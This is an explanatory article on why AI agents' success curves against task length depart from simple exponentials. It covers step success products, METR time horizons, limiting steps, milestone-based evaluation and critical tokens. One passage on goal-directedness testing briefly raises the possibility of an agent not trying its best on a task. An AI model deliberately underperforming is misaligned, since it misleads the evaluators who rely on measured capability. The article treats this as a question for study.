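# Unequal step and task difficulty, and why AI success curves are not simple exponentials

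## What success curves look like when every step is equally hard

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by taking many actions in a row, such as reading files, running commands and checking the output. Researchers who test agents often plot an agent's success rate against task length. The resulting success curve slopes downwards because longer tasks offer more chances to fail. If an agent finishes half of all one-hour tasks, we need to know the curve's exact shape to predict how often it will finish ten-minute or two-day tasks.

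The simplest model of a success curve assumes that all steps are equally hard. Steps in real tasks vary in difficulty, but the assumption gives exact predictions, and measured curves are easiest to understand by how they differ from those predictions.

### The uniform product

An agent completes a task of n steps only if it gets every step right. The step success rate is the chance that the agent gets through a step, given that it has reached it. If every step has the same success rate, p, and the steps are independent, meaning that what happened earlier in the attempt doesn't change the chance of passing the next step, then the agent gets through two steps with probability p × p and the whole task with probability p^n, which is called the uniform product.

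| Step success rate | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 81.7% | 36.4% | 13.3% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 60.6% | 138 |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 693 |

An agent that fails only one step in a hundred therefore fails nearly two thirds of 100-step tasks.

Multiplying step success rates along a task is correct whether or not the steps are independent, because each rate covers only attempts that reached the step. Independence matters when someone measures a step in isolation and then puts that rate into the formula. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found one way that independence fails, which is that language models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are still in the text they are working from. The paper's derivation also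 assumes that an agent never corrects an error, so a single error fails the task. Under the definition used here, an agent that makes an error and then recovers has still completed the step.

The formula can also be used to find the number of steps H that gives the success rate s the user wants for the whole task. Solving p^H = s gives H = ln(s)/ln(p), which Sinha and colleagues call the horizon length. If the step error e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −e, so the horizon is roughly −ln(s)/e, and halving the error about doubles the horizon. In the table, for example, raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 moves the 50% point from 69 steps to 138.

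A gain of half a percentage point would hardly show on a benchmark that tests single steps, yet here it doubles the length of task that the agent finishes half the time. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing when the horizon is still growing exponentially. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that two models can converge on accuracy while their horizons move further apart, because accuracy on a step can never exceed 100% but the horizon derived from it has no upper limit.

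### Hazard, half-life and the horizon ratios

Steps are hard to count because there is no agreed way to divide real work into them. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, avoids this problem by treating the task as continuous. Its central quantity is the hazard, which is the rate of failure at a given point in the task among attempts that have not yet failed. Having the same chance of success at every step corresponds to a constant hazard. If the hazard is λ per minute of task, the chance of completing a t-minute task without failing is e^(−λt), an exponential curve.

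An exponential curve has a half-life of ln(2)/λ, which is the increase in task length that halves the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour finishes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks, and its hazard rate, λ, is about 1.2% per minute. The exponential is also memoryless, meaning that an agent that has survived 50 minutes has the same chance of surviving the next ten as it had of surviving the first ten.

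One number thus fixes the whole curve, so the horizons at different success rates have fixed ratios to each other. The task length at which the success rate equals s is −ln(s)/λ. Dividing this by the half-life cancels λ and leaves ln(s)/ln(0.5). The ratio is 0.32 for 80% success, 0.15 for 90%, and 0.0145, or about 1/69, for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore achieve 80% success on tasks of 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of 9 minutes, and 99% on tasks of 52 seconds. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the task length by about ten.

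These ratios make the constant hazard assumption testable. If the horizons measured at two success rates don't have the predicted ratio, the curve is not exponential.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from one-second decisions, such as identifying which file is a shell script, through hour-long data-conversion jobs, to research engineering problems that take an expert eight hours or more.

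Length here means human working time. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that lacked such timings. Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports six runs per task for later evaluations.

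The last stage is a curve fit. For each agent METR fits

log odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that the fit chooses for that agent. When t equals h the log odds are zero and success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β governs how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. This is a log-logistic curve, and it differs from an exponential in having two adjustable numbers where the exponential has one, which leaves the ratio between the 80% and the 50% horizon free to take any value below one.

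With natural logarithms and β = 1, for instance, the odds of success are h/t. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. An exponential curve with the same 50% point gives 84% and 6%. The two curves are hard to tell apart on short tasks but far apart on long ones, where METR's data are thinnest. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 release, but it had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The fitting procedure can also introduce error. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting a single mistake in the procedure had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

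METR has since extended its measurements, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and METR still measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans.

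A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish faster than people do. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, and gives long ratings only to work that can't be split into independent pieces.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's success curves are roughly exponential, meaning that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. On this view, the 50% time horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The chance of success is also the same whether an hour of work is treated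 as one 60-minute task or as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed.

Ord relied on METR's published success rates for six agents, grouped by task length, and drew exponential curves beside METR's log-logistic ones. The exponentials fitted some agents better and others worse. Ord judged the two types of curve about equally good overall and preferred the exponential because it is simpler. That preference is reasonable, but Ord judged the fits from a chart and says in the essay that a proper statistical comparison is needed.

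The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is a sharper check on whether the hazard is constant. A constant hazard predicts a ratio of 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59, a ratio of 0.25. Ord attributed the gap to noise, which could well explain it for one model. But Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons across their models are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard implies about three times. All the ratios are below the prediction, though they aren't independent, because every model faced the same tasks and an odd batch of tasks would shift all the ratios together. Still, they suggest a curve flatter than an exponential, and later fits that let the hazard vary have tended to find it declining.

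The similar doubling times of the 50% and 80% horizons are also weaker evidence for a constant hazard than they seem. Kwa and colleagues found that these horizons double every 207 and 204 days, respectively. A constant hazard that halves every seven months would produce this pattern, but so would any other success curve that keeps its shape and stretches to the right, including METR's own with β held fixed. In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord acknowledges that the pattern does not depend on a constant hazard, but wrongly claims that dividing any hazard by k at all times multiplies every horizon by k. That holds only when the hazard is constant. If the accumulated hazard grew with the square root of task length, halving the hazard everywhere would quadruple the horizons.

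Human minutes are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A constant hazard per human-minute cannot produce this, because an agent with 95% success at two minutes would drop to 46% at thirty. Part of the reason may be that people spend time on things that lengthen a task without adding much that an agent could get wrong. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, between a quarter and three quarters of the time often went on reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

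Ord saw a further complication in the human testers' results. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes. But the human curve combines people of different ability, and an average of several exponentials with different half-lives falls more slowly than a single exponential.

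A footnote in Ord's essay applies the same reasoning to the agents. Each agent has its own curve, so the curve doesn't mix abilities, but it may well mix tasks that differ in difficulty per minute of human work. Averaging over those tasks would give a curve with a thicker tail and a hazard that seems to decline, even if the agent failed at a constant rate within each task.

### Two kinds of unequal difficulty

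The footnote concerns differences between tasks, which are almost certainly large, judging by METR's data. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. They also tested agents on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, including two that took the repository's maintainers five minutes each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, averaged full marks over five runs on one issue. It scored zero over eleven runs on the other, which mainly required simple comments in ten files, so a single failure rate per minute can't describe both issues.

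Difficulty also varies between the steps of one task. A programming job may consist of thirty routine edits and one obscure bug, and an agent that handles the edits easily may get stuck on the bug nearly every time. The hazard then jumps partway through the task, and the overall success rate is a product of unequal step success rates rather than p^n. This can happen when a single task is attempted repeatedly, with no averaging across tasks.

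## Multiplying unequal step rates within one task

A smaller version of that programming job might have ten steps. The agent completes each of nine routine edits 99% of the time and fixes the obscure bug half the time. Its chance of finishing the job is the product of the step success rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which here is 0.99^9 × 0.5, or about 46%.

Engineers have long used this rule for series systems, which fail as soon as any one part fails. According to a reliability handbook from the US Department of Defense, the team behind Germany's V-1 missile probably developed the first reliability model. NIST, the US standards institute, summarizes the rule as multiplying the reliabilities and adding the failure rates.

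Adding logarithms is often more convenient than multiplying success rates. The negative logarithm of a step's success rate, −ln(p), is the step's log failure, and the log failures of the steps add up to the log failure of the task. The nine routine edits contribute 0.010 each, or 0.09 together, and the bug contributes 0.69, which is 88% of the total. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses the same logarithms to model when splitting a job among several AI agents is worthwhile. In that model, every step adds text that a single agent has to carry into the next step, so conditions change along the chain even when each step involves the same work.

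### Why the average rate predicts too much

The success rates of the ten steps average 0.941. Treating every step as having this average rate gives a predicted task success rate of 0.941^10, or 54%, which is eight points too high. Using the average always overestimates task success when the step rates are unequal.

To prove this, suppose the rates have average A and aren't all equal. Then at least one rate, a, is below A and at least one, b, is above it. If we replace a with A and b with a + b − A, their sum doesn't change, so the average is still A. Their product rises from ab to A(a + b − A), an increase of (A − a)(b − A), which is positive. In the example, the first replacement turns 0.5 and 0.99 into 0.941 and 0.549, and their product rises from 0.495 to 0.517. Each replacement sets at least one more step to A and never lowers the product for the whole task. After at most n − 1 replacements,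 every step has rate A and the product is A^n, so the original product was at most A^n.

This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The geometric mean of the ten rates is 0.925, and raising that to the tenth power gives the correct 46%. But calculating the geometric mean requires either the individual rates or the success rate of the whole task, which is the quantity we were trying to predict.

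Using the average step rate can overstate a task's chance of success only by a limited amount. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies the relevant bound to multi-stage reasoning, where the chance of success is at least one minus the sum of the stages' failure probabilities. In the ten-step task those probabilities sum to 0.59, so ten steps that average 0.941 succeed together between 41% and 54% of the time. Mild differences between steps have little effect. For example, five steps at 0.98 and five at 0.902 have the same average and give 54.0%, against 54.4% for ten equal steps. The gap is larger when one or two steps account for most of the failure probability, and it can be larger still in longer tasks. A hundred steps that average 0.99 succeed together 37% of the time if their rates are equal, but never if 99 are certain to succeed and one is impossible.

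*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a method for making AI workflows more reliable, gives a product with a separate error rate for each step, then in the same line equates it to a single rate raised to the number of steps. Its figure of 36.6% for 100 steps is exact if every step has a 99% success rate, but is only the maximum if 99% is the average.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates a single success rate by running language models on a random subset of steps, which amounts to estimating the arithmetic average of the steps' rates. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Sampling is probably fairly safe there because the steps are much alike and the error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew. It would be riskier on the programming task, where a tester who sampled three of the ten steps would miss the bug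 70% of the time and would then predict 90% success.

### The cap set by the limiting step

No step success rate is above 1, so multiplying by the other rates can't raise the product. The success rate of the whole task therefore can't exceed the lowest step rate, which belongs to the limiting step. The bug caps the ten-step task at 50%, a tighter limit than the 54% from the average.

Improving the routine edits helps little because the bug caps the task's success rate at 50%. Perfecting all nine edits would raise the task's success rate from 46% to 50%, while raising the chance of fixing the bug from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to 82%.

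Total success is P = pᵢ × R, where pᵢ is the success rate of one step and R is the product of all the other rates. If pᵢ rises by d, P rises by d × R. Since R = P/pᵢ, the gain per unit of improvement is total success divided by the step's rate, so it is largest for the step with the lowest rate. Rausand, in the system reliability lecture slides *Component Importance*, presents this quantity as Birnbaum's measure, after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. For the bug it is 0.457/0.5, or 0.91, and for a routine edit it is 0.457/0.99, or 0.46. Improving the bug's rate by one percentage point therefore raises total success about twice as much as improving an edit's rate by one point.

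The factor of two explains only part of why fixing the bug matters so much more. The success rate on the bug can also rise by fifty points, while the rate on each edit can rise by only one. Rausand's slides define a second measure, improvement potential, as the gain from making a part perfect. It equals Birnbaum's measure multiplied by the part's failure probability. The bug's improvement potential is 46 points, about 99 times that of a single edit.

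When all the rates are high, Birnbaum's measure gives the steps nearly equal importance. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) has an example of three parts in series, with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. Their importance values are 0.950, 0.912 and 0.941 respectively. The least reliable part ranks highest, but the values are so close that the ranking alone is a weak reason to favour one part over another.

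How much each step can be improved also matters. Rausand suggests replacing perfection with the best reliability realistically attainable. If the bug is beyond current models and its rate can only be raised from 0.50 to 0.52, the gain is 1.8 points, while perfecting the nine edits would add 4.3. The formula also holds the other rates fixed, though in practice they may change. A cleaner result at one step can make later steps easier, making the true gain larger than P/pᵢ.

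### When many small risks outweigh one large one

The limiting step dominates until there are enough easy steps for their small log failures to add up to more than its own. If each easy step succeeds at rate p and the limiting step at rate q, the two contributions are equal at ln(q)/ln(p) easy steps. For p = 0.99 and q = 0.5, that is about 69 steps. Because q is 0.5, this is also the 50% horizon for a step rate of 0.99. A task with 69 routine edits and the bug would succeed about 25% of the time, with the edits together lowering the success rate as much as the bug does.

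With 200 edits, success falls to 7% and the edits account for three quarters of the log failure. Removing the bug would only raise success to 13%, while halving the failure rate of every edit, perhaps by using a generally more reliable model, would raise it to 18%. The bug is still the best single step to improve, because P/pᵢ is largest there however long the task is, but a small improvement to every edit now raises success more than removing the bug.

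The number of easy steps needed to outweigh the limiting step depends heavily on the success rates. If the limiting step succeeds 90% of the time and each easy step succeeds 99% of the time, it takes 11 easy steps. If those rates are 50% and 99.9%, it takes 693.

How success changes with length therefore depends on whether longer tasks bring more hard steps or only more easy ones. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. It assigns a higher error rate to a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a much lower one to the rest, then multiplies the success probabilities of the two groups. The paper cites a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context.

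How quickly success declines with the length of a text depends on how the number of key tokens grows. If it grows in proportion to length, the decline is still exponential. The decline is far gentler if each doubling of length adds only one key token, with a success rate of 0.9. Making a text a thousand times longer then multiplies the chance of success by about 0.9^10, or 0.35. If the number of key tokens stops growing, success levels off.

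Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured both error rates and the number of key tokens on one benchmark, so these shapes are hypotheses. The gentler curves also require the error rate of ordinary tokens to fall towards zero as the text goes on. If it levelled off at one in 10,000, ordinary tokens alone would cut success to 37% over 10,000 tokens, and the exponential decline would return.

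### How a hard step appears along the task

Suppose the bug is the seventh of the ten steps. The table shows the share of attempts that have not failed after each step, next to what that share would be if every step had the same success rate and the final success rate were unchanged.

| Steps completed | Bug at step 7 | Ten equal steps at 0.925 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 92% |
| 3 | 97% | 79% |
| 6 | 94% | 62% |
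| 7 | 47% | 58% |
| 8 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 46% | 46% |

When the steps are equal, survival declines smoothly. With the bug, the hazard is 1% at every step except one, where it is 50%, so survival halves at that step and is almost flat elsewhere. Someone who extrapolated from the first six steps would expect about 90% of attempts to finish.

The success curve also loses the memoryless property of an exponential. An attempt has a 46% chance of success at the start and a 97% chance right after it gets past the bug. Knowing that six of ten steps are done is therefore much less useful for predicting success than knowing that the bug is fixed.

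Moving the bug to another position leaves the final success rate at 46%, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but it changes where attempts fail. If the bug comes first, 92% of failed attempts fail there, compared with 84% if it comes last, because a few attempts then fail on an edit before reaching it. A count of failures by step therefore depends partly on the order of the steps, while the bug's share of log failure is 88% in any position.

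Such sudden drops are visible only to someone who knows the step rates of a single task. Averaging over many tasks blurs them and reverses the inequality between average and uniform product. It can also make a constant hazard look as if it varies, as Ord's footnote suggested and Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

### When the product rule fails

The product of the step success rates exactly equals the task success rate if the agent must complete every step and each rate covers everything the agent does at that step, including retries. Most errors in applying this rule come from rates that omit some of what the agent does at a step, or from tasks that don't require every step.

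If the agent has a 0.5 chance of fixing the bug in one try, can tell when a fix has failed, and can try once more, the step's success rate is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, provided the tries are independent. Success on the whole task rises from 46% to 69%. An agent that has misunderstood the bug will probably misunderstand it again, so the real gain is usually smaller. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* extends the product of step success rates to steps with their own limits on tries, but warns that a rate averaged over standalone inputs may not hold for the inputs that earlier stages produce.

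Recovery from mistakes causes a different error. An agent may make a mistake at the third step, notice it at the eighth and go back. If the third step is logged as failed even though the attempt succeeded, multiplying the step rates underestimates the task's success rate. This happens more with better models. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more than an early GPT-4 model, which tended to repeat failed actions. Ord had taken the rough fit of an exponential curve as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly. He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that the hazard probably isn't constant, which weakens that evidence.

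Alternative routes raise the cap. If the agent can also avoid the bug by rewriting the faulty module, and the rewrite works 60% of the time independently of the fix, at least one route works with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The whole task then succeeds 73% of the time. In a similar engineering example from NIST, a space probe's computer has a 45% chance of lasting a two-year mission, and adding a spare that switches on when the first fails raises the chance to 81%.

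The best part to improve also changes. Rausand shows that with two parallel parts, Birnbaum's measure of importance for each part is the other's failure probability, so improving the more reliable part helps more. A one-point improvement in the rewrite helps in the 50% of cases where the fix fails, while the same improvement in the fix helps in only the 40% where the rewrite fails.

Lenient grading has an even larger effect. If the grader accepts nine correct steps out of ten, and a failed step doesn't disturb the others, an agent with the same step rates passes 96% of the time.

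## Finding the step that limits success

To apply the product rule to a real agent, we have to estimate its step rates from records of its runs. For each step, we divide the number of runs that passed it by the number that reached it. Suppose an agent attempts the ten-step programming job 1,000 times, with the bug at step seven. About 941 runs reach the bug and 471 of them fix it, a rate of 50%. About 461 reach the last edit and 457 of them pass it, a rate of 99%.

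Dividing by all 1,000 runs instead would give 47% for the bug and 46% for the last edit, so the last edit would look like the limiting step. With this method, no step can score lower than the last one, because a run can't pass the last step without passing all the others.

### Early obstacles hide later ones

Fewer runs reach each successive step, so the later estimates are less certain. Suppose the agent fixes the bug only 5% of the time. Of 100 runs, about 94 reach the bug and five get past it. If all five pass the next edit, the estimated success rate for that edit is 100%, but a step with a true rate of 55% would produce five passes out of five about one time in twenty. If no run gets past the bug, the runs provide no evidence about the three steps after it, and one of them could be as hard as the bug.

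The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) met this problem on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over in many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the Anthropic model failed to finish Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems. The model stalled in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure says little about its ability on the industrial ones. A later version of the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

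AISI's other range at the time, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. If all 32 steps had the same success rate, 30% success overall would require 96.3% on each step, and failed runs would complete only about 12 steps on average. The real failed runs got further, which suggests that the harder steps come later, but with only seven runs the difference could be chance. The average also doesn't show where a hard step is, because it could be the same whether all seven runs stopped at one obstacle or at different points across the network.

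The runs also had a budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI found that the model was still making progress up to that limit. A run that uses up its budget during step 20 has neither passed that step nor hit a dead end. Survival analysts call such a run censored. It should count as a failure at step 20 when estimating how well the agent does with the same budget, but not when estimating what it could do with a larger one.

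Counting steps also requires a list of them. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has no planted route, so a fixed checklist might not match the path a model finds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Those totals can't show which step stopped GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some benchmarks now have very detailed checklists. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can replicate social science findings, has 3,128 gradable checkpoints for 39 tasks, or about 80 per task. Step rates are only as accurate as these kinds of checks. *MineExplorer* (2026), a benchmark set in Minecraft, compared its automatic milestone checks with human ratings of one model's runs on a five-point scale. Runs that passed every milestone averaged close to 4, and runs that failed every milestone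 averaged below 3. The passing runs were rated higher, as expected, but an accurate step rate requires each check to be correct, and averages over whole runs can't show that.

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used step scores earlier to rank solutions. It trained a model to estimate the chance that each step of a maths solution was correct, then scored each solution by either the product of those chances or the lowest one.

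### Starting runs partway through

Evaluators can learn about late steps by saving the state just before a step and starting extra runs there. If a task has four steps that each succeed 10% of the time, only one full run in 10,000 succeeds, and 400 full runs would most likely all fail. Dividing 400 runs equally among the four starting points would give about ten successes at each step, and multiplying the four measured success rates would give an estimate near one in 10,000.

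In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested this method, which Phuong and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. They used ten tasks in which each subtask depended on the one before, and ran the agent 100 times on each full task and 100 times from each milestone. The milestone runs started from states saved from the agent's own successful runs up to that point. When a full run counted as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the right order, the product agreed with the measured success rate, within its margin of error, on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the product was too low on seven of them. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to successful runs that didn't follow the prescribed milestones.

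The choice of saved state matters too. Phuong and colleagues started their runs from solutions written by people, which may be tidier than anything the agent would produce. Successes at different steps can also share a hidden cause, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes. Suppose an agent understands its assignment in half of its attempts, and passes both steps of a task if it does and neither if it doesn't. Multiplying the 50% success rates from fresh runs at each step would give 25%, but the agent completes the task half the time. Saving the agent's own states avoids this error, provided they preserve whatever the agent had understood.

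These assumptions matter most when every run fails. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs from each of four milestones. Forty failures on the full task would show, with 97.5% confidence, that the success rate was below 8.8%. With forty failures spread over four milestones, the upper bound on the full task's success rate drops to 8.8% to the fourth power, or about one in 16,600. That bound holds only if the agent would do no better at any milestone in actual use than it did from the prepared states, which we can't check from the test runs.

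The risk over many attempts also depends on whether a failure erases earlier progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at individual milestones such an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The limit is at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

### Chained problems and the product

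Testing each step alone takes even fewer resources, but *R-Horizon* (2025) shows that the resulting prediction can be far off. It links existing maths problems into chains by replacing a number in each later problem with a value that the model must calculate from the previous answer. The model solves the whole chain in one response and succeeds only if every answer is right. The table compares some of the results with the uniform product.

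| Model and problem set | One problem | Chain length | Uniform product | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME25 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME25 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME24 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |

The uniform products are rough estimates because they use a model's average accuracy on single problems. *R-Horizon* instead multiplies the pass rates of the particular problems in each chain. For the two R1-Qwen models it examined closely, measured accuracy still fell further below the prediction as chains grew longer. The shortfall isn't inevitable, since the product in the last row is nearly right.

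Most of the extra errors were ordinary mistakes on the problems, and mistakes in calculating the linking values were much rarer. R1-Qwen-7B also fell short of the product on chains of unlinked problems, though by less. Models often stopped after answering only some of the problems, and they spent more of their tokens on the early ones. As chains grew, the position of the 7B model's errors levelled off at around 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into the response, and that of a 32B model's errors at 8,000 to 10,000. The same problem is therefore harder as a late step in a chain than alone.

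A training experiment supports this. After training on chains of four problems, R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on eight-problem chains rose from 11.8% to 50.6%, while its accuracy on single problems rose only from 93.6% to 94.6%. Training on single problems raised single-problem accuracy slightly more, to 95.6%, but chain accuracy fell to 8.4%. The model was limited mostly by its difficulty getting through many problems in one response, which a single-problem test doesn't measure.

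*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a different purpose. It tests agents on subtasks such as estimating the heights of blocks, predicts how well they could build a tower if they fully used those abilities, and compares the prediction with how well they actually build it. An agent that falls short might not be trying its best, but the chained problems suggest another explanation, that subtasks become harder when combined.

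Grading only the last answer would have missed many of the errors. The R1-Qwen models got the last answer right far more often than they got every answer right, even though solving the last problem in principle requires solving all the others. *R-Horizon* suggests that the models had seen some of the problems in training.

### Do a few tokens carry most of the risk?

The smallest step a language model takes is a single token. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the uniform product in a Harvard lecture to argue that models that write one token after another are doomed. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. On his slide, he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Another version of the slide, quoted in PPC Land's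 *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the formula's assumption that errors are independent.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies two further assumptions, that e is the same at every position and that a model never recovers from an error. Even an e of 0.1% would halve success about every 700 tokens, and models now do far better than that. If R1-Qwen-7B's solutions to single MATH500 problems averaged 3,000 tokens, its accuracy of 93.6% would imply an e of about one in 45,000. But long correct answers show only that e is small. Success would still fall exponentially if a small e were constant, so the argument over the curve's shape depends on whether e stays constant as answers get longer.

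A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that models can notice and correct a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. This is a good objection if e is the rate of visible mistakes. It is weaker if e counts only the tokens after which a model will not reach a correct answer, because that excludes mistakes the model later corrects. Miranda proposes settling this by fitting curves of success against length, with and without a chance of recovery, for models whose work is checked by a program.

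Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the assumption that e is constant, arguing that 5 to 10% of tokens carry most of the risk. They cite findings that 9% of tokens depend on distant text and that changing 5 to 10% of carefully chosen tokens could flip a model's decision. Neither finding shows where a model's own answers go wrong, so it is still a hypothesis that these tokens are the risky ones.

Even the share of tokens that depend on distant text is uncertain. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the available context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. This figure and the 9% can both be right, because the 9% includes only tokens above a threshold and the 40% includes any improvement. The number of key tokens therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

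Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a correlation of −0.96 between task performance and LongPPL, which measures how badly a model predicts the key tokens. LongPPL did less well on short chains of reasoning. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested a small Google model and found correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, compared with 0.82 for a score that treats all tokens alike. Because LongPPL was meant for long documents, this result mainly limits the claim rather than refuting it.

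*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had seven small models each write one solution to each of 230 maths problems, then restarted the model 64 times from successive tokens in each solution and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They call a token a cliff if the success rate drops after it by more than ten percentage points plus a margin for sampling noise. Only 358 of the 1,610 solutions contained a cliff.

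Ko and colleagues then took the wrong solutions that contained a cliff and restarted the models from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, 60% of the runs from just before the cliff reached the correct answer, compared with 23% of those from just after it. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) similarly found that replacing suspected critical tokens in wrong solutions raised accuracy more than replacing random tokens.

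So a single token can do great damage, and the risk varies widely from token to token. But the slow decline in success that Arbuzov and colleagues propose also requires the number of risky tokens to grow more slowly than the length of the text, and neither experiment measured that. Also, 32% of the solutions with a cliff still reached the right answer.

### Does the same step fail every time?

Two agents can have the same average success rate per step for different reasons. Suppose one always fails a tenth of the steps and always passes the rest, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any step. Both pass about 90% of steps when they try each one once. Ten runs from just before each step would tell them apart, because the first agent would pass each step either every time or never, while the second would pass most steps eight to ten times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating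 Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise calls for several attempts at each task to assess how much an agent varies. The runs for each step should start from several saved states, because one bad state could make a chance failure look permanent.

Arbuzov and colleagues draw a similar distinction between systematic errors, which recur in every sample because the model lacks some knowledge, and idiosyncratic errors, which differ between samples. They acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance which kind a task will produce. Once several samples have been drawn, one clue is whether a majority vote over them improves the answer.

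The cliff data offer evidence on how often each kind occurs, but may not settle the question. Ko and colleagues call a cliff deterministic if the model gave the token a probability of about 99% or more, and sampled-off if the token was not the model's top choice. Deterministic cliffs made up 22% of the total for Llama-3.1-8B and 48% for Qwen3-8B, and their share grew with model size within both families. The paper concludes that larger models' failures come less from chance and more from near-certain choices.

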